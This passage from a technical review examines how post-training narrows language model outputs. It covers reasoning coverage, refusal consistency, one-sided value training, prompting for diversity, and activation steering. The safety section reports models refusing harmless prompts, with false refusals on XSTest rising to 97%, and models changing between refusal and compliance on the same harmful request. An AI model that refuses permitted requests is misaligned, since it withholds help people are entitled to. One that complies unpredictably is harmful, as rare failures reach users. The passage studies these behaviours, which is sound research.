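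But distillation doesn't always extend a model's range. Kim and colleagues also trained the base model on a teacher's solutions only to problems it could already solve at least occasionally. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model caught up when given many attempts, as it does with RLVR. They conclude that distillation extends a model's range only when it adds new knowledge. Scale could also explain the difference, because DeepSeek used about 800,000 solutions and Kim and colleagues used at most 30,000. Repeating their test with the same number of solutions, half of them to problems the base model can't solve, would separate the two explanations.

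In a more recent reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined SFT with reinforcement learning. They sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. They then used SFT on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, ten that the model had solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that it had failed to solve. Next they applied reinforcement learning, and they repeated the whole cycle three times. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

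The gain is large for so few teacher solutions, and it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably narrow a model's range. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds new methods on its own, because the teacher supplied the missing examples. At least three of the five "base" models had already been post-trained, so the method may have partly restored abilities that earlier stages had suppressed. Two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises the score on either by 3.3 points.

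Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve without such help, and other work that reports more progress from RLVR when researchers grade the reasoning as well as the answer. These results appear to conflict with the Omni-MATH run, in which more training reduced coverage. Both could hold if the outcome depends on the choice of problems and on how well the training preserves exploration. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. All the models in these experiments had 32 billion parameters or fewer.

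### Token entropy and answer entropy

Researchers often track token entropy during training because it takes little computation. It is a poor substitute for answer entropy, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, all almost certain except one that decides between the answers 12 and 18 with equal probability. Its average token entropy is about 0.003 nats and its answer entropy is 0.69. After training, it always answers 12, but at 50 points it is equally likely to use either of two interchangeable words. The average token entropy has risen to 0.17 nats, while the answer entropy has fallen to zero.

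Token entropy and answer entropy usually both fall in RLVR experiments. Yue and colleagues report that token entropy typically declines, and Kim and colleagues found the same for answer entropy, though neither group compared both on the same model. The closest real case of opposite movement is outside mathematics, in the Olmo 3 reasoning line, where stories became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning.

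Restoring a model's token entropy, or its uncertainty about the next token, need not restore the range of correct answers it can reach. On one set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues measured the RLVR model's token entropy as 0.22 at a temperature of 0.6. They then raised the temperature to 0.9 to match the base model's entropy of about 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A developer who monitors only token entropy could miss this remaining gap.

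### When narrowing helps and when it costs

The value of the lost variance depends on how someone chooses among the answers. Kim and colleagues' results on MATH500 allow three ways of using the same models to be compared:

| Model | Single attempt | Majority vote of 256 | At least one correct in 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Math, before RLVR | 60.6% | 72.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Math, after RLVR | 74.2% | 80.8% | 97.0% |
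| Qwen2.5 3B, before RLVR | 54.9% | 76.5% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after RLVR | 63.6% | 79.5% | 95.8% |

The narrowing clearly benefits someone who wants one reliable answer. It also helps with voting here, although voting adds less than before, with the smaller model gaining 6.6 points instead of 11.4. For the 3B model, a vote among the untrained model's answers beat a single answer from the trained model by 13 points, but it took 256 times as many attempts.

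Only the last column requires a way to recognise a correct answer, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests. With such a check, RLVR brought no gain at 256 attempts, and in Yue and colleagues' longest run it lowered the score on unfamiliar problems by about 5 points. Most users never sample that much, but the loss matters in search, where a team may be willing to pay for thousands of attempts at one hard problem if a single success is enough.

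Narrowing can also limit later training, since reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model produces. Dang and colleagues ran GRPO on three versions of their SFT models. The final SFT checkpoint improved slowly because it produced too few distinct solutions. An earlier, more varied checkpoint did better, and the version with averaged weights reached the highest accuracy with less data.

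## What happens to refusals and other safety behaviour?

Developers want a model to make the same decision every time someone sends it a dangerous request. Safety training makes models more consistent, but small open models still change their decision on 18% to 28% of harmful prompts when each prompt is sampled 20 times. Most such measurements cover finished instruct models, so they don't show how much variance RLHF removed.

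### Why rare failures matter more than the average

A model that behaves acceptably 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. To bring that chance below 1%, the failure rate would have to drop to about one in 10,000.

As with pass@k, the result also depends on how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose two models each fail in 1% of attempts across 1,000 dangerous prompts. Model A has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, while model B always fails on ten prompts and never on the others. If a tester sends each prompt once, both models fail about ten times. With 100 attempts per prompt, model A fails at least once on about 634 prompts, while model B still fails on only the same ten, which its developer can find and fix.

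Rare failures are also hard to find. If a model fails on 1% of its responses to a prompt, a tester who draws 20 samples has an 82% chance of seeing no failures, and would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Llama 2's worst answers

Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 with RLHF in the strict sense, using both rejection sampling and PPO. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports that as Meta added more safety data, the lowest scores from its safety reward model gradually disappeared, while helpfulness scores stayed about the same. Between the SFT model and later RLHF versions, the worst answers also dropped out and the whole distribution of scores moved up.

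"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" argues that SFT teaches a model to imitate its annotators' worst writing along with their best. Annotators vary less when they compare two answers than when they write their own, so the reward model quickly learns to give bad answers low scores.

A rise in reward scores is weak evidence by itself, because training aims to raise them. However, Meta's testers also found it harder to provoke violations. For the 7B model, successful prompts per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. Neither result shows how consistent the model is on a single prompt, because both combine answers to many different prompts.

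### How often does a refusal change?

Larsen (2025) measured consistency directly in *The Instability of Safety* by sending 876 harmful prompts to four instruct models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the label changed at least once.

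| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

Many of these changes are small. On average, about 95% of a prompt's 20 responses had the same label. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of prompts with a change fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. A higher temperature made decisions less consistent but did not make the models comply more often. Full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, perhaps because more of the responses were incoherent.

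Some of the measured changes come from the judge rather than the model. At temperature 0, 154 of the Qwen2.5 prompts produced five identical responses, but the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of these prompts. On the Llama responses, a different judge found a change in 32% of prompts, compared with 27.3% for the original judge. For the two models that both judges labelled, the share fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed. That filter may be too strict, since judges tend to disagree about borderline responses.

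Stability depended heavily on the type of request. Of 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but requests on which people disagree about the harm clearly contribute a lot to the headline rates. These models respond inconsistently to a broad range of borderline requests, whereas in theory a model at the RLHF optimum would switch sharply from answering to refusing at the point where most raters begin to prefer refusal.

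Across the four models, 13% of prompt-model pairs produced at least one fully compliant response in 20 samples. Within this group, the typical compliance rate was about half. The failures Larsen found were therefore mostly on requests where the model's responses were split between compliance and refusal, though 20 samples would miss most of the rarer failures.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because the majority label from three matches the majority label from all 20 about 95% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. That minimum is reasonable for a benchmark that reports a model's usual decision. But majority labels are a poor measure of rare failures, since a prompt that gets 19 refusals and one harmful answer still counts as a refusal.

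Newer commercial models also change their decisions, at least on harmless requests that they have refused. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) took benign prompts that a model had refused once and sent each one four more times. Claude Opus 5 gave a mix of refusals and answers on 30 of 297 prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 of 462 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 105 of 702. These shares, from 2% to 15%, depend heavily on how the study treats responses on which its two judges disagree. Under the most permissive rule, the share was between 22% and 35% for every model tested, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

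### The decision and the wording

A model's wording can change between runs without changing whether it refuses. At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, Qwen2.5 7B gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of Larsen's prompts, but the label stayed the same on 90.8%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) similarly found that between 12% and 58% of responses were identical when the researchers repeated a run, while the judgement of whether the model had refused changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. When the hardware processes prompts in different batches, tiny rounding differences can change one token, and the rest of the text then diverges.

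General diversity scores are therefore a poor test of safety. Ten refusals in ten different wordings would score high for diversity of wording, even though the model refused every time. Nine identical refusals and one harmful answer would have a mean pairwise distance of at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, because only 9 of the 45 pairs differ. A safety test needs to label the decision in each response and count the failures.

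In reasoning models, much of the variation in whether the model refuses arises before the answer begins. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought (the reasoning text that precedes an answer) and sampled five answers from each chain. They scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 1, then compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores with the average standard deviation of the five scores from each chain.

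In all four models, answers that followed the same chain of thought varied less than answers overall. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003. But this comparison can exaggerate the chain's influence. If one answer in 25 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the overall standard deviation is 0.196 and the average within chains is 0.08, even if the chain had no influence on the odd answer. Better evidence is that every model had some prompts on which its answers were almost evenly split overall but nearly always consistent within each chain. A tester who samples several answers from one chain would miss this variation, so each sample should include new reasoning.

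### The cost of uniform refusals

Training a model to refuse reliably can also make it refuse harmless requests. Touvron and colleagues found that false refusals became more common as they added safety data. The rate was only about 0.05% on ordinary prompts, but it was much higher on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2025) suggests that repetitive safety data is partly responsible. Many training examples pair very different dangerous prompts with nearly the same refusal. SFT calculates its loss only on the response, so the model may memorise the stock refusal and then apply it too widely.

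They compared about 100,000 responses from each of three safety datasets with 100,000 general ones. Their first-order token entropy measures how evenly a dataset uses its vocabulary, not how uncertain a model is about the next token. It was 12.05 for the general data and 9.18 for WildJailbreak, one of the safety datasets. If the unit is bits, these values correspond to about 4,200 and 580 equally common tokens. In WildJailbreak, 4.8% of two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5% in the general data. The other two safety datasets were more varied than WildJailbreak, with entropies of 10.05 and 11.11, although the abstract presents the WildJailbreak figures as typical of safety data.

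Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures with different shares of safety data and tested it on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one asking how to "smash" an exam. False refusals rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% with 40% safety data and 97% with only safety data.

The experiment links false refusals to the amount of safety data, not to its lack of variety. Separating the two would require varying the wording and reasons of the refusals in the data while keeping their number fixed. It is also strange that the model refused 63% of harmless prompts when trained without safety data. The experiment used only SFT, so it is not evidence about RLHF.

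To see what changed inside the model, the paper uses FlowLens, which records the residual stream (the vector that each layer reads and adds to) at the last token of every prompt. It then finds the directions in which these vectors vary most across prompts and layers. The researchers compared the third such direction in each model with the third in the model trained without safety data. The cosine similarity fell from 1 to 0.85 with 40% safety data and to 0.75 with safety data alone. False refusals also rose as the share of safety data increased, but the added safety data could have caused both changes independently.

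Their remedy adds a term to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is proportional to the variance of the residual vectors along direction $j$, $d$ is the number of directions, and γ is the weight of the term. The fraction is the share of variance in the top $k$ directions. Because training minimises the loss, the minus sign rewards concentration in those directions, but according to the abstract, the method penalises excessive concentration.

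The model's reported score on XSTest improved from 0.51 to 0.86, and its score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, improved from 0.74 to 0.84. Its general knowledge score did not change. But the paper's conflicting descriptions make it unclear why the method works, and the researchers did not test whether the refusals became more varied.

### Are the safer training methods less diverse?

If safety requires uniform behaviour, the safest training methods might also produce the least varied answers. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper from the computational linguistics conference EACL, compares six methods on LLaMA 7B: SFT, PPO, DPO, best-of-16, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad, while ORPO combines SFT with a preference term and needs no reference model. The table shows the percentage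 of harmful requests that each model answered at a temperature of 1.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (used in training) | BeaverTails (unfamiliar) | DataAdvisor (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |

The SFT model was trained without safety data, so the gap between it and the other models reflects the data as well as the method. PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO all used the same mix of general and safety preferences, so comparisons among them are fairer.

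The link between safety and diversity is weak. All six methods had similar scores on an average of three diversity measures. On the embedding measure alone, PPO, DPO, KTO and best-of-16 were less diverse than SFT, while ORPO was not. ORPO was also the least safe of the four preference-trained models on unfamiliar prompts, which fits a trade-off between the two. However, KTO was also less diverse than SFT on that measure, yet it answered far more harmful DataAdvisor requests than PPO or DPO. The study didn't report how often a model switched between refusing and answering the same harmful request.

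Greater safety did not reduce factual accuracy. DPO and KTO had the best factual results on unfamiliar prompts, according to an AI judge that agreed with human annotators on 78% of factual comparisons. DPO's main drawback was its long answers.

When Janiak and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1, the share of harmful DataAdvisor requests that best-of-16 answered fell from 88.1% to 73.9%, probably because the reward model had more varied answers to choose from. The same change made little difference to SFT or DPO. The researchers suggest this may reflect the overconfidence of preference-trained models.

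Best-of-16 still failed far more often than it would have if errors were independent. If the SFT model answered every DataAdvisor request with the same 91.3% probability, 77% of sets of 16 responses would contain at least one refusal, and a reward model that always scored refusals highest would leave only 23% of requests answered. Either the SFT model almost never refused certain prompts, or the reward model often scored a harmful answer above a refusal.

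Reinforcement learning can also reduce uncertainty on unsafe prompts without reducing it much elsewhere. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on safety prompts, using either SFT or reinforcement learning against a preference-based reward model. They measured token entropy at words such as "wait" and "but", where the reasoning might change direction. On unsafe prompts, this entropy fell from 0.24 bits to 0.12 with SFT and 0.09 with reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 with SFT but only to 3.00 with reinforcement learning.

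Reinforcement learning also gave the higher safety scores. Jia and colleagues attribute the SFT model's weaker reasoning to its lower entropy, but its accuracy on those mathematics problems rose from 46.3% to 46.9% after SFT. The entropy figures come from one model reading fixed passages, so they don't show whether its final answers became more uniform.

Many developers train a model further with RLVR after its safety training. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, use the formula for the RLHF optimum to work out when this should affect safety. Let $g$ be the chance that a line of reasoning solves the task, $s$ the chance that it is safe, and $w = \exp(g/\beta)$. At the optimum, the change in average safety is

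$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and average safety doesn't change. Cho and colleagues report that RLVR maintained or improved safety in Qwen2.5 models tested on five sets of harmful prompts. The theory treats each prompt separately, but in a real model, training on mathematics changes parameters that also affect refusals. Average safety could also stay the same while the model goes from failing predictably on a few prompts to failing rarely on many.

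## Can prompts or internal edits bring out what training narrowed?

Prompts can bring out much of the variety that training narrowed. In 100 separate requests for a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet named California 95 times and only one other state. When the prompt asked for a batch of states with their probabilities, the model named 20. But heavy training towards one side of a question can make a model ignore explicit requests for the other side. Researchers can also try to recover variety by editing a model's internal state while it writes, but there is less evidence that this works, and the side effects are stranger.

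A behaviour can be rare by default and still be easy to prompt. Suppose two models each recommend pottery 99% of the time when someone asks for a hobby. Ten repeats of the question have a 90% chance of producing nothing but pottery from either model. When the user asks for a competitive hobby, one model suggests chess, while the other still suggests pottery and would need further training to suggest anything else. Both get the same diversity score on the original question, so most before-and-after studies can't distinguish them.

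### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues trained and tested models on CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, which express opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and the choice reflects how comfortable people are with uncertainty. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, which made 12 runs per set-up. They trained on 1,417 questions and kept the rest, including every question about work and family, for testing.

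They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant, so its runs show the effect of further one-sided training, not the effect of turning a base model into an instruct model.

The researchers asked the model each unseen question in three ways. A neutral prompt measured its default answer. A steering prompt described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it, even against its own inclination. A recognition prompt described one side and asked which of the two answers expressed it. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides, and as recognised only if it identified the right answer for both. The researchers also removed the answer options and had an AI judge rate the model's free-text answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The table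 shows the averages for Llama 3.1, with free-text scores flipped where necessary so that 7 means full agreement with the trained side (for the default) or with the instruction (for steering).

| Llama 3.1 | Default on trained side | Steerable | Recognised | Free text: default | Free text: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% | 6.09 | 5.85 |
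| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% | 5.44 | 6.63 |

(The first row's defaults are exactly in the middle because each dimension has one run in each direction.)

Multiple-choice steerability collapsed quickly and almost completely. It had fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates, and it was just as low on work and family questions, which the model had never trained on. When steering failed, the model chose the trained side regardless of the prompt. SFT had the same general effect on the other two model families.

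The model remained much more steerable in free text than in multiple choice. It still followed instructions towards the trained side almost perfectly. Its score for instructions towards the other side fell from 6.28 to 5.12, a clear loss but still above the balanced score of 4. At one late checkpoint, the model followed instructions towards both sides on only 0.7% of multiple-choice questions, yet its written answers still leaned towards the opposing view on average when the prompt asked for it. For GPT-4.1 mini, free-text steerability stayed high until the last two checkpoints.

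### Does a weaker KL penalty make it worse?

The clearest evidence comes from the DPO runs by Dierking and colleagues. Here β is the usual penalty weight, but they define it as the inverse, so their large values correspond to small ones here. Nearly all the defaults moved to the trained side at every β, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. Two models can therefore have almost the same one-sided default while only one still responds to a request for the other side.

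The RLHF runs on Llama 3.1 showed a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. The trained side won on 52% of neutral questions at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05 and about 90% at β = 0.02. The share stayed between 86% and 96% at smaller values down to β = 0.001. Steerability fell during training at every β, and faster at smaller β.

In free text, β had the opposite effect on steerability. After 48 updates, the RLHF models were all nearly as steerable as before training. By the end of training, their scores had dropped to between 4.3 and 5.5, and the model trained with a stronger penalty (β = 0.1) scored lower (4.31) than the one trained with a weaker penalty (β = 0.001), which scored 5.38.

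The free-text result is hard to interpret because these RLHF runs were unusual. Ordinary PPO applies the reward and the KL penalty to whole sampled answers, but here the researchers calculated both exactly, over the two answer options alone. The penalty therefore constrained the balance between those two options but not the rest of the model's text. The judge rejected 31% of free-text answers as malformed at β = 0.1 and 33% at β = 0.001. General damage to the model may account for part of the lost steerability, though it doesn't explain why the smaller β did better.

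The researchers also varied how much the simulated raters disagreed, by flipping the preference on a random share of the training questions. At β = 0.001, the default reached the trained side on 92% of questions with unanimous raters, 93% with a 75/25 split and 70% with a 55/45 split, so a three-to-one majority had about the same effect as a unanimous one. The reward models trained on the 55/45 data usually scored the two answers within 0.01 of each other, but at β = 0.001 a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer at the optimum by about 22,000. The 70% figure is consistent with a mix of such small gaps, some of which favored the answer most raters rejected.

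### Can't or won't?

A model might fail to take the opposing side because it can no longer tell which answer expresses that side, or because it can tell but doesn't comply. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and they used the recognition prompts to separate them. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. On a smaller group, recognition succeeded but steering failed. They conclude that "won't" failures explain only a small share of the loss.

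The recognition test can't fully support that conclusion. Training had rewarded the model for picking the trained side's answer from a pair, and the recognition prompt presents the same kind of pair. A model with a strong habit of picking that answer would fail the test even if it still had the information needed to pass. The free-text results suggest such a habit, because a model that had lost information about the opposing side's beliefs could not argue for that side in its own words.

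The repair experiment also suggests that the collapsed SFT models still had the knowledge. The researchers trained these models further, using only recognition questions. Within a small number of updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default mostly stayed on the trained side. Steerability ended higher than before any of the training. The researchers note that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so the models may have carried over a skill from recognition to steering.

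They then repeated the SFT and the repair with Pew survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans hold opposite views. Recognition and steering were less closely linked here, since one-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65% and again changed the default little.

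These models seem to have lost mostly the link between an instruction and an answer. Developers can repair it with few resources, but that doesn't help a user who has only the prompt. The main tests used only one form of instruction, so worked examples or a more forceful prompt might have succeeded. Each configuration was also trained only once, and Dierking and colleagues say the set-up is not meant to represent deployed models, whose training mixes many goals. For evidence on released models, they cite *Spectrum Tuning* (2026), which found instruct models less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

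### Asking for several answers at once

Ordinary assistants retain much more variety than their repeated answers suggest. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, whose work on typicality bias came up earlier, proposed a prompt called Verbalized Sampling. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user writes something like "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee." In their example, the first prompt produced the same joke about a mugging five times, while the second produced five different jokes.

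They argue that each kind of prompt has its own most likely response. A request for one joke will most likely get a very typical one, while a request for a list of five will most likely get five different jokes. They also argue that asking for probabilities with the list makes the model reproduce the spread it learned in pretraining. But the model writes these probabilities as text, and they may not match how often it would give each answer. In one of the paper's examples, Alaska gets 17% and South Dakota 11% among US states, which are unlikely to match how often people mention them.

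They compared the prompt with single requests and with a plain request for a list, drawing 30 texts per topic with each method. The table gives the average diversity of meaning across the models tested, as a percentage. It also gives ratings from 30 people per task, who scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Single requests | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
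| Poems: diversity of meaning | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories: diversity of meaning | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes: diversity of meaning | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems: human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories: human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes: human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized Sampling, which asks for a list of responses with their probabilities, made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as asking for one response at a time. Measured by embeddings, a plain list without probabilities produced most of that gain (59% on stories, 66% on poems and 89% on jokes). Human raters, however, found that the plain list hardly increased diversity in stories and poems, and that asking for probabilities did increase it. For jokes, they also saw little difference between the two kinds of list.

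Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that their prompt recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. A prompt can therefore still bring out much of the variety, though the exact share depends on how diversity is measured. The prompt raised diversity after each post-training stage they tested. It also helped larger models more, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 1.5 to 2 times as much as their smaller versions.

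An independent comparison was less favourable to Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured the share of valid answers to simple questions that a model covered when it could give up to 100 answers. A plain request to generate all the answers covered 92.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89.3% and 77.6%, respectively. Adding probabilities to the plain request raised coverage slightly for Llama, to 93.8%, but lowered it for GPT-4o, to 87.2%. The paper left the method out of its main experiments because it did no better than the plain request.

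Differences in tasks and models could help explain why the two papers seem to disagree. A plain list works well for questions with a fixed set of short answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found the same on their own questions of this type, where single requests covered 10% of the correct answers, a plain list 64% and Verbalized Sampling 67%. Asking for probabilities seems to matter more for poems and stories, which the later coverage figures don't include. Llama 8B and GPT-4o may also be too weak to show the full benefit, which tends to grow with model size.

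Asking for a list increases variety partly because the model can avoid repeating items it has already written. This variety is within one response, and the model's distribution over single answers stays the same. Someone who wants one unpredictable answer has to ask for a list and then choose from it at random, outside the model. In tests with simulated die rolls, the KL divergence from a fair die across the models tested was 0.926 with single requests, 0.058 with plain lists and 0.027 with Verbalized Sampling.

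*PRISM* (2026), a sampling paper unrelated to the PRISM dataset of contested topics, argues that existing methods rarely let users control how diverse a model's outputs are. Verbalized Sampling offers some of this control. When the prompt asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for responses with probabilities below a threshold, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.001 made its poems, stories and jokes more varied. The threshold can be used to adjust diversity even if the model's stated probabilities are wrong.

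### Narrowing a base model without training it

Yang and colleagues instead asked how little it takes to narrow a base model's output. In their "nudging" experiment, the base version of Llama 3 70B wrote most of each answer. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word instead. Most of these words came near the start, and the base model's branching factor, its effective number of choices per token, then fell rapidly. An opening such as "Sure" apparently leads into a kind of text that the base model can already predict easily.

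They take this as evidence that post-training mostly selects a way of writing already learned in pretraining. Part of the drop is unsurprising, because the small model supplied words exactly where the base model was most uncertain. A control in which another base model supplied the words would show how much of the drop depends on the assistant's style. In their other experiment, inserting random tokens raised the branching factor, so inserted text doesn't automatically narrow a model's output, though random tokens are very different from fluent words.

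Nudging shows that a varied model contains a narrow one, but this doesn't imply that the variety survives training. Training could select one way of writing and also weaken the others, as it did in the one-sided value experiments.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether new information can widen the range of what instruct models may write next. They gave models a task and a partial plan, followed by a message from the environment. The branching factor was higher when the message reported an event that ruined part of the plan than when it reported normal progress. This difference was smaller in more heavily post-trained models.

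### Changing the model from the inside

Activation steering changes a model's internal state instead of its prompt or weights. It adds a fixed vector to that state while the model generates text, usually a vector that separates examples with some trait from examples without it. A multiplier sets the strength and direction of the change.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, used this method to study what happened to partisanship in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work trained a simple classifier on the Instruct model's internal states for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and found a direction that separated Republican from Democratic tweets well. Tam ran 84 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be...", through the base and Instruct models and measured each model's position along that direction.

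The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.235. The Instruct model's scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so their variance was about 91% lower. The texts reflected this difference. The base model called Medicare for All a disaster and continued the ACLU prompt in the organisation's own voice, while the Instruct model described policies neutrally and listed arguments.

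This variance measures how far an internal score moves between 84 different prompts, not output variance, which would be how much ten answers to one prompt differ. The comparison with the base model is also shaky, because the direction comes from the Instruct model. Tam accepts that the base model's scores can't be read as partisan leanings without a classifier trained on the base model.

To find out what the direction consists of, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Five features matched recognisable political content, such as attacks on Biden or progressive advocacy. They were sometimes active in the base model but were not active in the Instruct model on any of the 84 prompts. In the steering test, Tam then pushed both models along two of these features, three style features, and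 the full partisan direction, using 12 prompts and five strengths.

Pushing on single features changed the base model's text but barely changed the Instruct model's. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when pushed towards attacks on Biden, and a moral imperative when pushed towards progressive advocacy. The Instruct model gave a balanced description both times, with at most a slight shift in framing.

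Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its causal link to the output. Tam's finding that steering moved the partisan score equally in both models is not evidence for this, because adding the same vector always shifts the score by the same amount. The claim that the link was cut also conflicts with the earlier work the paper builds on, in which pushing the same Instruct model along the full partisan direction changed its text, including its stance. The link may be weak rather than cut. A push of a given strength along the full direction moves the partisan score by 12, while an equal push along a single feature moves it by less than 1.5.

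A result from one model and one trait can show that a behaviour may disappear from a model's ordinary output and still leave something inside the model that an edit can use. How often this happens is still unknown, as is whether it applies to refusals, writing style or factual errors. The result also isn't direct evidence about PPO, as Tam acknowledges, because Llama 3.1's post-training included no reinforcement learning.

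### Does the change stay where it was aimed?

The amount of variance left after training is an unreliable guide to whether someone can change a particular behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet had almost no output variance when naming a state, yet a different prompt easily changed its answers. In Larsen's safety tests, models' decisions on the same harmful prompt varied at random, and nothing suggests that a user or developer could direct the variation.

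The second half of the claim, that everything else stays the same, has been tested much less. Prompts have an advantage here because they don't change the weights and so can't affect other people's conversations, but they can still change other features of the same response. Zhang, Yu and colleagues checked this with 300 factual questions. On average, the top answer was right 31.0% of the time with direct prompting and 32.9% with Verbalized Sampling. They also report that Verbalized Sampling maintained safety.

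The effect varied between models. The chance that at least one of five answers was right rose from 25.6% to 38.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet but fell from 60.3% to 49.8% for Qwen3 235B. On questions with many correct answers, single requests were almost always right, while about 4% of the answers in both kinds of list were wrong. The standard version of the prompt also somewhat lowered the quality of creative writing, especially in small models. In simulated conversations about donating to charity, it made donation amounts more realistic, but the simulated donors still used more complex language than real people did.

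Retraining carries more risk because it changes the model for everyone. The recognition training that restored steerability left 90% of defaults unchanged on average. In one of the 12 runs, though, the default fell back to the trained side on only 35% of questions, and in another, only 21% of the free-text answers were usable. Dierking and colleagues tested each run only on the dimension it had trained, so the results don't show whether pushing a model towards individualism also changed its answers about hierarchy, its refusals or its accuracy.

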